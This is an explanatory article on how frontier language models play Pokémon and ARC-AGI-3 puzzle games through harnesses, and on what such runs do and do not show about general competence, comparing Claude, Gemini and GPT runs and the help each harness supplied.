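# Unfamiliar video games as tests of general competence in frontier AI models

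## How a language model plays a game, and what an unfamiliar game can test

Large language models are programs that take in text, and in recent versions images, and produce text. The most capable general-purpose ones at any given time are called frontier models. People mostly use them to answer questions, write software and handle documents, but since early 2025 people have also had them play video games in public. In February 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, charted Claude's progress through Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy role-playing game, in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025). A month later an independent developer, Joel Zhang, began streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the sister game Pokémon Blue, and Google described his runs in its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes tests for AI,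 instead presents small puzzle games that the foundation's own studio designed so that no player, human or machine, would have seen them before.

Games are appealing as tests partly for practical reasons. In *TextQuests*, a benchmark of text-based games, Long Phan, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety argue that open-ended play requires long stretches of self-directed reasoning over a growing record, yet is easy to score. Another reason is the hope that a model able to work out an unfamiliar game could do the same in an unfamiliar job. Anthropic made a similar inference from the start, expecting the persistence Claude showed in Pokémon to help developers build AI agents for many kinds of work. Whether winning a game supports that inference depends largely on how the model won.

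### One turn of play

A language model cannot press buttons itself, so it plays a game through a harness, which many writers call a scaffold. Anthropic defines a harness as the system that lets a model act as an agent by processing inputs, managing the model's calls to outside tools and returning the results.

A turn of Pokémon goes roughly like this. The game runs in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The harness takes a screenshot, may add some text about the state of the game, and sends both to the model along with its standing instructions and the record of earlier turns. The model writes out its reasoning, then names an input, such as "up, up, A". The harness passes those presses to the emulator and takes a new screenshot, and the next turn begins. Each turn is a step and each input that changes the game is an action, so a single step can contain several actions. Engadget's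 *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* describes how Claude receives nothing between screenshots. If the second of four presses walks the character into a tree, the model neither sees nor hears the bump, and has to work out afterwards why the character is not where it should be.

ARC-AGI-3 uses a simpler version of the same loop. Instead of a screenshot, the model gets a grid of coloured cells, which a harness can pass on as numbers, and it replies with one action. Nothing in the game moves until the model replies.

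A model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the history of the game each time, and that history keeps growing. The context window, which is the amount of text and images a model can take into account at once, sets a hard limit, and a game that runs to tens of thousands of turns will reach it many times. Even before that, the model retrieves any one thing from the window less accurately as the window fills, a problem that Anthropic's guidance for developers calls "context rot". The usual remedies are to delete old tool outputs, to let the model keep a file of notes outside the window, and to compact the history, which means replacing it with a summary.

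Zhang's harness for Gemini adds several things to this simple loop. According to Google's description, reprinted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the harness replaces the history with a summary every 100 turns. Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini reads the same history and criticises the play, looking for hallucinations among other things. The player model also gets data directly from the game's memory, some of it overlaid on the screenshot.

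Replacing a model's history with a summary can make it repeat itself more. *DeLoop* (2026) tested this on 300 coding tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. With its full history, the model's rate of falling into loops of repeated actions was 29.0%, and it solved 31.7% of the tasks. With a standard rolling summary, the loop rate rose to 57.3% and the success rate fell to 25.1%. Five other styles of summary, including one with warnings about actions, had only slightly lower loop rates (50% to 54%). The tasks were short, the model was small, and summarizing began at only 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so these results don't directly measure how a frontier model would do in a game like Pokémon. But they do show that a player may go in circles because the summary dropped the record of what it already tried, which has little to do with its skill at the game.

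A result therefore reflects both the model and its harness, as Anthropic says of agent tests in general. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a forum post from the early months of the streams, compared the two public runs and concluded that they were "not a rigorous benchmark", because different people had developed the harnesses independently and Zhang was still adjusting his during the run. *Research Notes*, an anonymous account of running three models on Pokémon Red, also found that performance depended heavily on the scaffold and the tools.

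### What "unfamiliar" can mean

People call a game unfamiliar to a model in at least three senses, and they come apart.

A game can be unfamiliar to a model in three ways. First, the developer may never have trained the model on it with reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Second, the model's training text may not describe the game. Third, the game's rules may be new even to someone who has played and read about many games. New levels for a famous puzzle game would be unfamiliar in the first two ways but not the third, because they use the same rules.

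Pokémon Red is unfamiliar to a language model at most in the sense that the model has not practiced playing it. Players have been writing walkthroughs of it since the 1990s, and its rules are about as well documented as those of any game. Outsiders cannot confirm the lack of practice, because they cannot inspect a company's training. Anthropic presented Pokémon as one of the "more unexpected" tasks on which its new model had improved. This is consistent with the model having had no training on the game, but the company did not say so explicitly.

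ARC-AGI-3 aims at all three. The designers tried to avoid any likeness to existing games, left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, and kept most of the games private. Still, no game is entirely new. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper deliberately allows what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, namely that objects persist and collide, that things fall, and that some of them seem to pursue goals. Humans know all this before they start the first level, and presumably so does a model that has read about it. Nobody can practise on the private games, but they share a format with 25 public ones, so a developer could practise on similar games. ARC-AGI-3 therefore aims for "no practice" but can't guarantee it.

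### Skill, and how cheaply a player acquires it

Earlier game-playing systems show why a high score on one game is little evidence of general competence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat leading Go players, and OpenAI Five beat professionals at the team battle game Dota 2. Each system could only play the game its makers had built or trained it for.

François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, drew the general lesson in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). With enough built-in knowledge or enough training data, an experimenter can "buy" whatever level of skill they like on a given task, and the purchase hides how well the system generalises. So Chollet proposed to measure something else. Intelligence, on his definition, is skill-acquisition efficiency: how well a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences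 into skill at tasks, over some range of tasks, given how hard those tasks are to generalise to. Stripped of its subscripts, the core of his formula is a ratio:

$$\text{efficiency on a task} \approx \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the relevant information the system has before it starts, and experience is the relevant information it picks up while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the shortest adequate solution that the shortest solution to the practice situations does not already provide, so it is zero if practice covers everything. Chollet averages the ratio over the possible courses of practice and then over the tasks in range, weighting each task by how much it matters. He measures all the quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that would do the job. Nobody can calculate that length in general,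 so the formula guides the design of tests but does not itself produce scores.

Suppose two players both finish Pokémon Red, one by reciting a walkthrough and the other without ever having heard of the game. Judged only by whether they finished, they are equally skilled. But the first player's priors are enormous and the walkthrough leaves almost nothing to generalise, so that player's ratio is near zero.

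*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. That seems right, and the weaker claim is enough for interpreting game results. If a model learns unfamiliar games quickly, that is evidence of a useful general ability, whether or not we call it intelligence.

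Chollet also distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. A system shows system-centric generalisation when it handles situations that it has not itself encountered, and developer-aware generalisation when it handles situations that neither it nor its developer has encountered. Zhang's harness for Pokémon Blue illustrates the difference. Near the end of the game, the player must push boulders around a dungeon in the right order. According to the Google description in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts*, the harness included a tool for these puzzles, which was another copy of Gemini with a specialised prompt. Gemini may well have been facing each boulder room for the first time, but the person who wrote the prompt already knew about the puzzles, so solving them could show system-centric generalisation at most.

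ARC Prize warns that if a system is given a lot of task-specific knowledge that a human newcomer lacks, its score starts to measure how clever the developer was. The foundation therefore intends its official ARC-AGI-3 ranking for models that nobody has specially prepared for the games, like people who arrive at a testing centre without having studied. But the developer of a frontier model is a company that can read about a public test and prepare its model for it, and the score alone does not show whether it has.

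### Four explanations of a win

A model may do well at a game because it recalls what it read about the game, because the harness did the hard part, because the developer trained it for this test, or because of transfer, which means using abilities it acquired on quite different tasks. Only transfer supports the larger hope that the model can do unfamiliar jobs. All four explanations can be true of a single run, but they lead to different predictions, so researchers can look for evidence that distinguishes them.

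A model that relies on remembered walkthroughs should plan well but get lost in caves. Walkthroughs cover the plot thoroughly, including which gym comes next and which creature beats which, but they contain much less about the character's immediate surroundings, such as which grey tile is the door or whether the ledge to the left is a wall. This pattern has to be interpreted carefully, because a model with poor vision would also get lost in caves, and a model with excellent general abilities would still use a walkthrough it remembered. Success where recall cannot help, as when someone changes the story or the map, is more telling.

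If a model's performance depends on its harness, it should fall sharply when the harness is removed and the model is unchanged. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that on a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University. On another public game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The kind of help also matters. A prompt about boulder puzzles provides part of a solution, but a notes file provides none, so a model that fails without one has shown a limit of its memory rather than an inability to solve the puzzles. The foundation expects the most general ideas in harnesses to become part of the companies' own products, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique. That would make it hard to define what counts as testing a model without help.

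Targeted training is training on the test itself or on tasks made to resemble it. It should raise scores sharply on the publicised test but not much on near variants. How far the gain extends depends on what the developer did, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper distinguishes two cases. In task-specific overfitting, the system or its harness reflects knowledge of the same games it is tested on, and testing it on private games is enough to reveal this. In domain-specific overfitting, the developer trains the model on many synthetic games that resemble the test games, or puts strategies for this style of game into the harness. The gain would then extend to the private games too, and would fade only on games of another style.

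One could look for that fading between successive versions of a test. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches to the ARC-AGI series. They treated transfer across versions as the critical diagnostic because they could not tell better reasoning from contamination or tuning to the benchmark within one version. For every family of method, they found scores two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. Those figures date from February 2026, and the best models have improved a good deal since. The drop is also weaker evidence of targeted training than it seems, because ARC Prize deliberately made the second version harder. Even a system whose developer had never heard of the first version would probably score lower on the second. A drop would point to targeted training if it were much bigger than the drop for humans, or for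 other models of similar general ability, on the same pair of tests.

If a model's gains come from transfer, they should be broadly similar across new games, including obscure games that no company would bother to train for and games written after the model was finished. *On the Measure of Intelligence* had already suggested testing game-playing systems on variants of a game that they did not know in advance. A model does not have to play well to show transfer. Going from hopeless to mediocre on twenty unknown games at once is better evidence of transfer than going from good to perfect on a famous game.

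Real runs rarely isolate these factors. Claude finished Pokémon Red after more than a year of attempts with successive models. *On getting unstuck* attributes this to steady improvement in memory and spatial reasoning, less tunnel vision, and, in part, scaffolding. Separating these causes would require changing only the model, then only the harness, then only the game. The public Pokémon streams began by changing only the model, but the harness soon changed too.

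## Claude's public runs through Pokémon Red

David Hershey, who helps Anthropic's customers build AI agents, first connected Claude to Pokémon Red in June 2024. In an interview, MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), he said that customers were building impressive agents and he wanted his own way to experiment, preferably a fun one. He also complained that most existing tests mark a single answer to a single prompt, and that very few check whether a model can take in new information, try something else and stay coherent for hours. Ten hours of work is hard to grade, but in Pokémon a player has either beaten a gym leader or not. The game has eight of these bosses, who each give a badge when beaten. After the eighth, the player crosses a cave called Victory Road to reach the final battles. Hershey's colleague Dianne Na Penn similarly told The Information that multiple-choice questions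 can't show how well a model pursues a goal on its own.

Hershey wanted to give Claude as little preparation as possible. He could have programmed a route for it to finish the game, but he told Engadget that this would have tested whether Claude can follow instructions, which everyone at Anthropic already knew it could. He said that Anthropic had not trained the model on Pokémon, both to MLOps Community and in an Ars Technica interview that Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *AI can't beat Pokémon* quotes at length. Claude did have an outline of the game from text it had read, for instance that there are eight badges and that Brock gives the first. Hershey was speaking about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025, so his statement about training doesn't cover later models.

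Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the game starts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet left the house and wandered, and its October 2024 update got as far as picking a first Pokémon. Hershey considered streaming the updated version, but the stream would have lasted only about twelve hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges in roughly 35,000 steps (which Hershey and the early spectators call "actions"), and Anthropic put it on Twitch in February 2025. Hershey suspected that it would not finish the game, and he expected trouble in the Safari Zone, which the player has to cross within a fixed number of paces.

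### The help Claude had

The original harness gave Claude three tools. One pressed buttons, and one edited a "knowledge base", a set of notes that stayed in the prompt. The third, the navigator, walked the character to a spot Claude chose on the current screen, because Claude was poor at finding routes. After each input Claude received a screenshot and some text that the harness had read from the game's memory. According to michaelyliu6, a blogger who reconstructed the system from the first stream, the text gave the character's coordinates, badges, money and items, and the health and moves of each Pokémon. An overlay on the screenshot marked the tiles the character could walk on. About every 30 steps Claude wrote a summary and the harness cleared the history. A second model, known to viewers as Critic Claude, then checked the notes for errors and gaps.

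That is more help than it sounds. *Research Notes* describes starting from a simpler harness that Hershey had published, then adding the coloured overlay because the models kept trying to walk through tables and mistook open ground for buildings. Without a text label naming the current location, the models made up a location, and one decided it must have teleported four cities away. qingze's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* repeats the screenshots-only run of Pokémon FireRed that Anthropic later used to present Fable 5. It points out that even Anthropic's published starter harness feeds the model full text from the game's memory.

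Hershey kept changing the harness, and not always in Claude's favour. After the second run of 3.7 Sonnet, he added short-term and long-term note files. But his most common edit with each new model was to delete things. He had filled the prompt with "band aids" to stop particular stupid mistakes, and a newer model played better without them. By the time of Opus 4.5, in late 2025, he had removed a number of tailored prompts, added support for travelling on water, and made one kind of maze easier to read. By Opus 4.7's run, the critic was also gone, as were hints about interpreting the graphics and limits on note files and button presses. Opus 4.7 got a tool for zooming in on part of the screen, another for storing screenshots as a visual reference, and permission to send longer sequences of buttons in one step.

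### A false belief in Mt. Moon

Mt. Moon is a cave with a few levels, between the first and second gyms. According to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a spectator's report from the first weeks of the stream, 3.7 Sonnet spent 78 hours there in its second run. At the report's estimate of about 10,000 steps per 40 hours of play, that is nearly 20,000 steps. Claude walked in loops, tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten, and inched along solid walls looking for exits. The run ended at 35,000 steps, after Claude had left the cave, because it never worked out that it had to visit a character called Bill.

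The third run produced the best-known failure of the series. When all of a player's Pokémon faint, the game returns the player to the last Pokémon Center (a kind of hospital) they visited. This happened to Claude well inside the Mt. Moon cave. The centre was on the near side of the cave, but Claude concluded that it had come out on the far side. It wrote "cleared Mt. Moon" in its list of achievements and deleted its notes on the route. The critic strongly reinforced the mistake by insisting that Claude had beaten the cave and could go straight on to the next city. So whenever Claude found itself in Mt. Moon again, it reasoned that it must have gone backwards, and it let its whole team faint on purpose to get out. justismills, a blogger following the stream, counted at least eight of these deliberate defeats in a row. By then Claude had written a file called "mt_moon_blackout_strategy", and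 it took each return to the centre as another success. Engadget, however, described the same trick as one of Claude's more novel solutions.

Claude's memory worked here, but what it remembered was false. justismills saw this as a general weakness of harnesses, because at every step the model may write down a wrong idea, and the error-checking meant to catch it will sometimes reinforce it. On that view, only a better model would help. A reader objected that it would be enough to ask another copy of Claude, with almost none of the accumulated context, whether the plan sounded sensible.

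If the critic mainly reviewed the notes, as michaelyliu6 describes, it could catch two notes that contradicted each other, but it had little basis for rejecting notes that were consistent and wrong. The reader's suggestion would avoid this problem, at least where Claude's general knowledge of the game was right. *Research Notes* found a similar critic useful on balance, although the critic occasionally picked up a hallucination from the player and passed it on. Claude eventually got through Mt. Moon in a little under three days, compared with a little over three on the previous attempt. justismills thought this meant the new harness was helping slightly, but with two attempts, a difference of a few hours could easily be luck.

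That run later stalled for good. In April 2025 it was at about 215,000 steps and had made no notable progress for about 100,000 of them. Claude kept crossing Mt. Moon, getting stuck, and using a Pokémon's digging ability to return to the start, a loop it repeated more than 100 times.

Observers disagreed about the cause. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* blamed poor memory and "executive function", meaning planning, priorities and attention. About a month later, the same author wrote in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* that vision might be the main obstacle. *Research Notes* said bad vision had "almost certainly" killed the run, because Claude couldn't tell a tree it needed to cut down from the ordinary trees around it. It considered memory a less serious problem than people assumed, provided the harness handled it sensibly. Hershey pointed to both memory and vision.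 He said Claude had a hard time keeping track of what it had already tried, and he suspected that the training data contained few detailed descriptions of anything resembling a Game Boy screen. In *One of the World’s Most Advanced AI Agents Is Completely Stuck*, Landymore reports Hershey's guess that Claude would do better in a more realistic-looking game. Landymore also reports his example of something Claude did well, which was usually realising that it had to look elsewhere when the game sent it next door to find a professor who wasn't there.

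Some of the mockery at the time was unfair, because people get stuck in this game too. One commenter on the spectator's report had failed, at eight or nine, to leave the first room, because the exit is a mat that you have to stand on while pressing down. The Information's reporter had spent a day or more in Mt. Moon at about the same age. The commenter thought Claude's planning might even be at human level when considered separately from its memory, especially its visual memory, which looked worse than a six-year-old's. The spectator replied that a child who is stuck for that long tries new things and learns from the mistakes. That difference seems more important, and either memory or planning could explain it.

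### Opus 4.5 and the two big buildings

The next four models to play (Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5) reached the same part of the story faster but got no further. The obstacles were the Team Rocket Hideout, a maze with floor tiles that send the player sliding, and the gym of the fourth leader, Erika. Opus 4.5 was the first model to get past both.

To enter Erika's gym, the player has to cut down a tree. According to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, by another long-time viewer, Claude spent about four days and 8,000 steps circling the building. It correctly identified that cutting was involved, but tried to cut through the roof. It then gave up and went to the Hideout, where it lost 9,000 steps because it was confident that its goal lay to the right, while the only way forward was over two arrow tiles to its left. It returned to the gym over 13,000 steps after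 leaving and found the tree almost at once.

The same viewer thought that Claude's vision had improved greatly. Opus 4.5 recognised doors, shops and major characters as soon as they came on screen. But it tended to miss things it wasn't looking for, and it sometimes saw things it badly needed where they weren't, as when it mistook a grey wall for the lift it had been hunting for hours. The tree is good evidence for this reading, because Claude walked past it while looking for an open path and then spotted it minutes later on the way back. If the image resolution had been too low, Claude should have missed the tree both times.

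The two worst obstacles came next. One was Silph Co., an office tower with many floors, where the player needs a key card that is lying on the ground. Opus 4.5 took just over 50,000 steps to get the card, compared with 29,000 for the entire game up to that point. Viewers mainly blamed Claude's fixed belief that items on the ground were worthless, which led it to ignore the card on the rare occasions when it noticed it. Often it mistook the card for an unimportant character. Claude's poor vision made this worse, as did the size of the building, which was too large for it to keep track of in its notes. It eventually picked up the card for no reason that anyone could identify.

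Claude needed about 112,000 steps to get through the Cinnabar Mansion, where switches open some barriers and close others. Viewers attributed this to poor reasoning and record-keeping. Claude could not work out which switch position opened which barriers, and it kept writing wrong conclusions in its notes. It appeared to find the key by chance. The two buildings together account for about 70% of the 230,000 steps Opus 4.5 had used by the time it was struggling in Victory Road.

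The Safari Zone, where Hershey had expected 3.7 Sonnet to get stuck, took Opus 4.5 only about 8,000 steps, by contrast, with a fairly disciplined search and decent notes. Claude left behind an item it would need later, but its notes made the trip back quick. Because Opus 4.5 depended on its notes, it could repeat a route competently with a good one, but a single wrong assumption in a note could delay it for days.

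### Whether Opus 4.6 could see the switches

Opus 4.6 took over in early 2026 and reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, where Opus 4.5 had needed something like 200,000. Then it stopped there for months. In Victory Road the player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor to open barriers. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, but the later ones have far too many possibilities for that. (Google's *Gemini 2.5* had finished the sister game back in May 2025 with a stronger harness, whose boulder-puzzle tool Zhang added after the model had solved two of these four puzzles by itself.)

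Viewers usually attributed the trouble Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had with the boulder puzzles to an inability to see the switches, but another regular viewer disagreed, based on Claude's written reasoning. Opus 4.6 did notice that one tile looked different, but usually took it for an item, in which it had little interest, or for floor decoration. Sometimes it wrote that the tile might be a switch, and sometimes it pushed the boulder there deliberately. But it rarely found the likely target first and then planned the pushes. It would have the idea, get distracted by a ladder, and go back to trying positions more or less at random. At one point Claude wrote down what a switch looks like, which helped with the following puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its memory.

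That note seems to favour the second account. Claude could see the switch at least some of the time, because it described it well enough to help itself later. But it did better once it had a description to go by, so recognising the switch was also a large part of the difficulty. Opus 4.6 saw an odd tile and didn't connect it with the boulder. The problem was probably neither simply bad eyesight nor purely bad strategy. A child playing for the first time doesn't know what the switches look like either, but by that stage does know what an item looks like and can rule out that the switch is one.

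Opus 4.7 could identify the switches without the new zoom tool, and it finished the game in May 2026. It still had trouble with the puzzles. In one, its notes and stored screenshots both placed the switch to the left, but it took nearly a day to settle on pushing the boulder left. It may also have been lucky. Earlier Claudes often dug their way out of a cave when they got confused, which undoes progress on the puzzles. Opus 4.7 happened to have no Pokémon that could learn to dig, and it threw away the item that teaches the move. One viewer thought this mattered, but another pointed out that Opus 4.7 could quickly solve the puzzles again from its notes, so digging would only have wasted time.

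Hershey told Engadget in spring 2025 that Claude might lack only a few small skills needed to finish the game, in which case finishing it would not be very interesting. Viewers interpreted the result in a similar way. They thought Opus 4.7 was somewhat better than 4.6 and that its improved vision had removed the one remaining obstacle. Some wondered whether it had received special training, but the gains seemed to continue earlier progress.

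Over the whole series, the small gains add up to a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took diligent notes but rarely seemed to read them, while Opus 4.5 used its notes well enough to seem to remember the last 15 minutes. Opus 4.5 never realised that walking in front of a trainer starts a fight, but Opus 4.7 did and walked around them. After a narrow loss in the final battles, Opus 4.7 bought healing items for the next attempt and remembered to use them, the sort of planning viewers had found missing a year before.

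The later models also noticed sooner when something wasn't working. This mostly helped, but it also led Opus 4.7 to leave Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, to fetch a move that lights it up. It could have finished the cave without the move because the harness was already marking the walkable tiles.

### Why the step counts don't compare

A graph of steps against progress makes the later models look much more efficient, partly because Opus 4.7 could put more button presses into each step than earlier models could. One viewer guessed that Opus 4.7 needed more presses in total than Opus 4.6. It could also press the A button several times in one step to get through dialogue and menus, so random battles took fewer steps and less context. But Hershey presumably lifted the limit because the newer model could use long sequences sensibly, whereas an older model with the same freedom might just have walked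 into more walls.

Counting button presses wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because the navigator turns one request from Claude into as many presses as the walk requires. Counting hours is no better, because the pace varies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed about 250 steps an hour, while Opus 4.5 took 48,854 steps in a little over 300 hours, or roughly 160 an hour. The order of events also differs between runs, since the game lets players do many of its tasks in any order. Opus 4.7 went back and forth between unfinished dungeons, so a smooth line from one milestone to the next leaves out a lot of travelling.

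Some differences are too large for any of this to explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent about three days in Mt. Moon in each of two runs, taking nearly 20,000 steps there in the first. Claude Opus 4.5 got through it in about 1,000 steps.

### One run per model

Nearly every model after 3.7 Sonnet got only one public run, often a short one, because Hershey started again when a new model came out. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* estimated that a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs, which might take a year, and by then there would be new models to test. Claude's time in Mt. Moon alone varied greatly between attempts, depending on where it happened to wander.

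The series establishes fairly well where and how Claude failed. Four models in a row stopped at the same two places, and then two more got bogged down in Victory Road. If the cause had been bad luck, the trouble spots would have been scattered across the map. Some kinds of failure also recurred in quite different settings, especially Claude writing down a false assumption and then no longer questioning it. The gradual improvement is also hard to doubt, particularly because Hershey was removing some kinds of help over the same period.

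The runs don't show how much of the improvement came from the models themselves. Opus 4.5 got through the Rocket Hideout after Hershey had labelled the maze's sliding tiles as obstructions and made the harness wait for the character to stop spinning before taking a screenshot. The viewer who reported these changes thought they made the maze easier but not trivial. That is plausible, but nobody ran Sonnet 4.5 through the altered maze for comparison. With Opus 4.7, the model, the tools and the number of buttons per step all changed at once. When readers asked how the older models would do in the newest harness, the people who had followed the stream most closely didn't know.

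Short runs from a saved game could answer this without a year of full playthroughs. The harness already saves the game state as it goes, so a tester could load the same save at the entrance to Victory Road and run Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 from there twenty times each, with and without the zoom and screenshot tools. Further runs, with a sentence in the prompt describing what a switch looks like, would largely settle whether Opus 4.6's problem was recognition or strategy.

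## Pokémon runs with more and with less help

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, a year before Claude finished Red, and OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Red that August. Gemini 3 Pro later finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer sequel. These dates are a poor comparison of the models because each company's models played in a different harness, and Gemini's gave it far more help than Claude's. Anthropic's June 2026 time-lapse video *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision* shows a Claude model finishing FireRed, a remake of Red, from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra data from the game. By the end of July GPT-5.6 Sol had also finished FireRed with a vision-only harness, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

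### What each harness supplied

Joel Zhang described his Gemini harness on the stream's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compared the Claude, GPT and Gemini harnesses as they stood in mid-2025. The table's entries for GPT-5 and for Gemini 3 Pro's harness come from that comparison, so Gemini 3 Pro may have had somewhat different tools when it played. Blank cells mark details missing from the published accounts.

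| Model | Game | Date | Map or memory data | Navigation tools | Helper agents | Code execution | Time or steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | Finished May 2025 | Data from game memory, text map of explored areas | Path-finding agent | Path-finder, boulder puzzles, critic | | 813 hours, 106,505 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | Restarted May 22, 2025 | As in first run | As in first run | As in first run | | Probably 406 hours |
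| GPT-5 | Red | August 2025 | Location, team, money, tile colours, minimap built by the model | | | | 6,470 steps |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | Late 2025 | Object positions, tile properties | Path-finding agent | Path-finder | Yes | 17 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | June 2026 | None | None | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | FireRed | By July 2026 | None | | | | |

Karten and colleagues report that Gemini took 406 hours on Blue, while a long-time viewer of the streams gives 813 hours and 106,505 steps for the original run. They are probably describing different runs. Zhang was still changing the harness during the first one, then started again with a wiped memory and a promise not to intervene unless Gemini became hopelessly stuck. If the 406 hours refer to this second run, it took half as long as the first, though it used a newer version of Gemini as well as a finished harness. Karten and colleagues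 also attribute a 173-hour completion to Gemini 3 Pro without naming the game. It can't be the 17-day run on Crystal, because 173 hours is only about seven days.

The step counts are even harder to compare. As Karten and colleagues point out, the projects have no shared definition of a step, an action or a turn, so GPT-5's 6,470 steps are not necessarily about sixteen times better than Gemini's 106,505. The streams also freeze the game while the model thinks, so a step count measures neither button presses nor thinking time.

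### What the help takes out of the game

Gemini's text map filled in as it explored, so Gemini did not have to remember where it had been or work out which parts of a cave it had missed. This seems to have mattered a lot. When the stream continued after the first victory, Gemini promptly got lost in Mt. Moon. One follower of the stream suggested that the map was now part of the problem, because it had no unexplored areas left to guide Gemini.

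Zhang argued that the map wasn't cheating, because people build mental maps as they play and current models could not do this by themselves. *Research Notes* supports his claim about the models. When they drew their own maps out of text characters, the results were often nonsense, with inconsistent coordinates and routes pointing the wrong way. Giving them the game's own record of which tiles block movement didn't help. But if the models couldn't make a map, supplying one removed a real part of the task.

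A path-finder takes over local planning, the choice of individual moves to reach a nearby place. How much planning this leaves to the model depends on what kind of path-finder it is. Claude's navigator was ordinary software, while Zhang's was another copy of Gemini, which had to find the route by reasoning, for instance by working through a search algorithm in its reasoning text. Google's *Gemini 2.5* reports that this copy often reasoned over more than 100,000 tokens of context and found paths of up to 50 moves, and in an extreme case 150. Gemini was therefore still doing the planning, though Zhang had contributed the map, a separate prompt, and the idea of giving this job to a dedicated copy.

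That last contribution may matter more than it seems. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a commentary on Google's report, highlights the report's finding that the main player got worse as its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. It tended to repeat actions from its long history instead of making new plans. A path-finding copy's context could also be long, but it contained only one problem and a map, with no earlier actions to repeat.

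The boulder agent removed more of the difficulty. In Victory Road, the hard part for Claude Opus 4.6 had been connecting an odd-looking tile with the boulder. A model that calls an agent for boulder puzzles has already identified the puzzle, and only the right sequence of pushes is left to find. That isn't trivial, but the prompt already contained most of what a new player has to discover. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokemon Blue* gives Gemini some credit for choosing when to call its helpers, since this suggests that it could tell routine situations from difficult ones. That's fair, but having a tool named after a difficult situation makes the situation easier to recognise.

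Zhang's critic, "Guidance Gemini", took over some of the work of noticing mistakes. It also wrote a "walkthrough" of what to do next, based only on what Gemini remembered from training, which was often wrong or incomplete. Zhang had considered giving the model an outside walkthrough but decided against it to keep things fair. He says his interventions in the first run were general improvements, except that he told Gemini it had to speak to a certain character twice to get a key. But these improvements could be fairly specific. According to one follower, the prompt included a reminder to use Surf, the move for crossing water, on long trips with water in the middle.

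Code execution differs from other kinds of help because it lets the model build its own tools. For example, the model can write a path-finder, which turns a spatial reasoning problem into a programming problem, and these models are much better at programming. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that during the Crystal run, Gemini 3 Pro made a tool called "press_sequence" to get around a restriction on complex button inputs. Gemini came up with this tool itself, although the harness had to allow it.

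Claims that a harness is "vision-only" need checking. The blogger qingze, who repeated the opening of the Fable 5 run, looked through nine of the better-known open-source Pokémon harnesses. Some were described as showing the model only the screen but also gave it coordinates from the game's memory. In one, the screenshot never reached the model. Only one gave the model nothing but screenshots, and it stopped after 100 turns because it had no way of keeping a memory.

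### Several models in one harness

The simplest way to keep differences in harness from affecting a comparison is to use the same harness for every model. *Research Notes* did this on a small scale in spring 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. It started from Hershey's basic harness and added aids one at a time, which cost about $30 per 2,000 steps.

Some additions did much less than expected. The models could attach permanent labels to places on the map, such as "door to the Pokémon Center". This stopped them forgetting buildings they had just seen, but only after the prompt pressed them to use the labels, and an occasional false label could mislead a model for hundreds of actions. Blue squares on tiles that the model had already visited were meant to push it towards new ground, but mostly failed to. They worked better once the prompt told Claude to do a "depth-first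 search", which means following each branch to its end before trying the next. Claude then made a credible attempt at Viridian Forest, but gave up just short of the exit. It could already explore systematically to some extent, but hadn't recognised that it needed to.

The gap between Claude and Gemini looked enormous on the public streams, but it shrank when the two had nearly equal help. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* noted that Gemini had used about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000 and was further along in the game. *Research Notes* put Gemini slightly ahead because of its better vision, but questioned whether it was meaningfully better in the same harness. Gemini's lead on the streams might even have been due to seeing one tree that Claude couldn't.

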